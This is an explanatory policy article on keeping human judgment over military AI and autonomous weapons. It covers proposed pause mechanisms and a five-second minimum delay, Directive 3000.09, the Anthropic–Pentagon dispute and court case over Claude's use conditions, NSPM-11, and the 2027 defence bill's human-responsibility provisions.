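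Scharre fears a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before people can stop them. He told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to build circuit breakers for war, because nobody can call a timeout. A stock exchange can pause every trader at once and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, but if one army pauses, its enemy can keep firing, and deaths can't be reversed.

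Armed forces can still build circuit breakers into their own weapons. For example, a swarm of 200 drones could be required to stop after every ten attacks until a person renews its permission. If the software starts to mistake buses for army lorries, the swarm can make at most ten attacks before somebody can check the results. DiNapoli describes similar oversight, in which a person cannot follow every drone but can correct the swarm when some drones behave unexpectedly. He compares this to microwaving popcorn, where the cook doesn't control each kernel but can stop the machine if the popcorn starts to burn. The comparison understates how serious the early mistakes are, since each one might kill a busload of people.

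If only one side has to pause, it can accept the delay when it is attacking and has time to wait. The delay is much more dangerous for a ship with missiles heading toward it. Two rivals could agree to build similar pauses into the forces they keep near each other. This would reduce the danger of a flash war, but each would have to trust that the other's software really contained the pauses.

### A five-second minimum

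Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack and the attack itself. Commanders could waive the minimum for a mission if they notified Congress. It would not apply to systems that defend against incoming munitions, such as C-RAM or Trophy, which protects vehicles from anti-tank rockets and has only milliseconds to react.

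Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for the figure in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik. The argument relies largely on research into drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding kept improving with more time, up to about seven seconds. This is reasonable evidence that one second is too short. But a driver can look directly at the road, while a weapons operator may have to judge whether the computer has correctly identified the object shown as a symbol on a screen.

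Viteznik bases an upper limit of about ten seconds on research in which delaying position updates by that long made it harder to identify friendly forces. The delay made the information stale, so the finding is not evidence against giving people longer to think.

The Patriot example is also doubtful. Viteznik writes that the operator had less than ten seconds before the missile hit the British Tornado in 2003, but British investigators gave a figure of about a minute. If that figure is right, the crew had far more than the proposed five-second minimum and still made the mistake. Viteznik does not claim that five seconds would have prevented the accident, and says the minimum makes good judgment possible but does not guarantee it.

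The rule would need several additions to achieve even that. A five-second delay could mean that the weapon fires unless somebody objects, or that it fires only if somebody approves. The group says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which suggests that the weapon would need approval, and the law should explicitly require it. The law should also limit how many decisions one person can face at once. If ten recommendations arrive together, the operator has five seconds for all of them, or half a second each. And if a drone has lost its radio link, nobody can intervene during the delay.

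How much a five-second minimum delay matters depends on the type of fighting. It makes no difference to the planned strike on ten buildings. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in that time, which a homing weapon can probably correct for. But if two armed robots see each other at close range and one fires after one second while the other has to wait five, the second will probably lose. Viteznik accepts that the minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems without one.

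The exemptions remove much of this drawback in missile defence, but not in a fight between armed vehicles. An enemy tank that is about to fire is a platform, not an incoming munition, so the five-second rule would apply to it unless a commander had waived it. In a large war, commanders might waive the rule everywhere on the first day. The requirement to notify Congress would at least record who had waived it, and Congress could make each waiver expire after a few weeks unless the commander justified it again.

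## Who can require a human decision

Directive 3000.09 binds people who work for the Defense Department, but the department wrote it and can rewrite it. A rule that a defense secretary cannot simply set aside has to come from elsewhere, such as the president, Congress or the AI supplier's contract. All three were in dispute in 2026, after Anthropic refused to supply its model Claude to the Pentagon without two conditions.

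### A rule that its author can change

The department doesn't need a vote in Congress to waive the directive's senior reviews or to rewrite the whole policy, as the president ordered in June 2026.

Congress has responded mainly by requiring the department to keep it informed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three duties that Congress added in successive annual defence acts. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 act, it must also notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

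These duties don't let Congress veto anything, and a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees heard about the waiver. But members who know about a waiver can question officials or cut the weapon's funding.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 suggests why some members want more than notice. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claims that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means an AI system does not quite do what people intend.

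### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

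In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which ruled out both prohibitions. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". He relied on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude products that somebody could use to sabotage, spy on or manipulate its systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days.

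The bombing of Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline, while Claude was reportedly still part of the Maven targeting system. Anthropic's conditions did not obviously forbid this use. They applied to weapons that attack without a human decision, not to software that recommends targets to an officer, so they would probably not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab.

### The reasons on each side

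Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved. He also worried that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of a person's life. He considered a promise to obey the law insufficient because this might be lawful.

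The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions.

That objection has some force. Suppose Claude helps run an air-defence network, and the commander switches the network to automatic during a missile raid. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is "lethal autonomous warfare". The commander can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide, and the lawyers weren't elected to make such decisions.

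Anthropic's best reply is that the requirement for human judgment is department policy, not a statute. If the department dropped it, a contract for "any lawful use" might allow the weapons officials said they did not want.

The Pentagon was also free to buy from another supplier. Ending the contract would have been an ordinary response to a disagreement over terms. The designation went further by restricting how other defence contractors could use Claude in their Pentagon work.

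### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but kept some limits. According to an extract OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit may rule out very little, because the directive requires human judgment over the use of force rather than human control of each attack.

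OpenAI argued that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later rewrite of the directive would not loosen the contract. If that is right, the 2023 directive could still limit the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models after the Pentagon replaced the directive.

After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against intentional surveillance of Americans. It also planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and to involve staff with security clearances, which would give it some chance of noticing a breach. Elon Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses and announced no comparable limits.

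These agreements show that a condition is weak when only one supplier insists on it. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from doing the same work with another company's model.

### The case in court

The Pentagon had made two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, Press Rundown reports. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a security risk under the 2018 law.

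The majority had to decide only whether the department could treat Anthropic's product as a risk, not whether the company's conditions were sensible. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", even with no evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's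 warning that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they don't establish how often it declines to do so.

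Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only remove the label. No court is likely to make the Pentagon sign a contract containing the two conditions.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers and commanders

In June 2026 the president extended much of the Pentagon's position to all the national security agencies. The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US personnel depend on. Companies also must not be able to "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

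As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes these companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and its head must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The basic aim is reasonable, since few people would want a company to be able to switch off a missile-warning system during a billing dispute. But the wording could also cover ordinary safeguards. A filter that blocks requests to track protesters prevents a use of the system, and so does a model trained to refuse them. A contract forbidding the tracking would not prevent it, because the software would still work and the company could only complain or sue afterwards. The memorandum does not clearly distinguish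 these cases.

NSPM-11 states that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable". The sentence refers to the duties in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum has no equivalent sentence about lethal force. For weapons, it relies on the updated directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command".

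Accountability gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it doesn't require anyone to make a particular decision. A commander can be answerable for a strike that a machine chose while the commander was asleep. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who will conduct it. It also quotes an expert, Tsotniashvili, who thinks that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

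The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court. It replaced President Biden's NSM-25, and a later president could replace it just as easily.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress can make a rule that neither the Pentagon nor the president can repeal alone. On 4 June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). He then added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). Liang found that the Senate committee's text largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed but included substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

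The committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the text would also ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

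The word "appropriate" comes from the directive and is flexible. Putting it in a statute makes the requirement harder to repeal but no more precise. The committee made it somewhat more concrete by listing what systems must have, including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop an attack, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. Text published by Senator Coons's office (2026) similarly requires that operators keep a means "to disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. These provisions mostly describe a human on the loop and don't require a person to approve each shot.

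Kelly's separate bill defines ultimate human responsibility as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". This includes understanding the setting in which the weapon operates and being able to supervise or stop it "when appropriate given system design". The bill repeats that qualification in its rules on supervision, intervention and manual control. A manufacturer could therefore build a drone with no radio link and argue that intervention was not appropriate given its design, even though the rule is supposed to govern that design.

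A separate check in Kelly's bill might catch such a drone. Before the department could field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision, its director of operational testing would have to certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility. Independent testers would first try to jam and deceive the weapon. Unlike the directive, the bill has no emergency waiver. But the testing director is a Pentagon official, and Liang reports that the department's 2027 budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

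The bill's main duties apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. They would probably cover software such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 generally leaves out. Such software would have to keep records and give operators enough information to understand it. Operators could report doubts about a system "without fear of reprisal". Kelly's bill does not cover surveillance, however, because it deals with physical force.

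According to Bloomberg Law, the committee's text bans using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Taken literally, this would stop a military base from using AI to watch its own front gate, so the full text presumably has exceptions. Liang considers the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

The public seems to favour a rule of this kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* cites the group's own poll, in which 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. But the poll's alternative was to leave those decisions "entirely to AI systems", which neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had proposed.

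The House passed its version, which also covers software that recommends targets, on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released a draft that combined the House bill with the Senate committee's. The next day, *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) described provisions in the draft meant to restrain Hegseth on other matters. The wording on human responsibility dates from June, and the negotiators could keep, change or drop it.

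The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Congress is therefore promoting autonomous systems while considering how to limit them.

### Testing the four routes

| | Who can change or waive it | Who can see a breach | Weapons | Surveillance |
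|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The department; its deputy secretary can waive senior reviews | Department officials; Congress gets notice of waivers | Yes | No |
| NSPM-11 | The president | Mainly the agencies and the White House | In general terms | Bars unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Senate committee's text, if enacted | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The department, its testers and Congress, through records and reports | Yes | Yes, but less specifically than rival bills |
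| Anthropic's conditions | The two parties together; the Pentagon can end the contract | Anthropic, if it can see how agencies use Claude | Fully autonomous ones | Mass surveillance of Americans |

Suppose a commander wants to send 200 drones with no radio link into a city for three days to find and attack armed men. Suppose also that a military intelligence agency wants an AI model to buy location records and list everyone who attended a protest.

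Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval or a waiver for the drones but does not cover the protest list. NSPM-11 requires both systems to be controllable and all surveillance to be lawful, and leaves agency officials and their lawyers to apply those rules. The Senate committee's text would require appropriate human judgment over the drones' attacks and would probably restrict the list too. But if the FBI made the list instead, a rule written for the Defense Department might not apply.

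Anthropic's conditions would most clearly forbid the drones, and would also forbid the list if it counted as mass surveillance. But they apply only if the software is Claude, and enforcing them depends on Anthropic finding out about a violation. On a classified network, the company might see little more than the number of requests, or nothing at all.

Of the four, only a statute would bind every supplier and survive a change of secretary or president. It could set exact requirements, such as the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. But Congress could write waivers into it, and a president might claim that parts of it interfere with the power to command the armed forces.

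The rules would be harder to enforce than to write. If a drone destroyed a family's house abroad, the family would have little chance of suing in an American court, so Congress would have to do most of the enforcing through hearings and budgets. Both the committee's text and Kelly's bill would create a central record of failures and near misses. Kelly's bill would count cases in which a system selected the wrong target and a person stopped the attack, and would require classified briefings to Congress at least twice a year. The Pentagon would collect the reports, so members of Congress would also need a way to learn about incidents that nobody had recorded.
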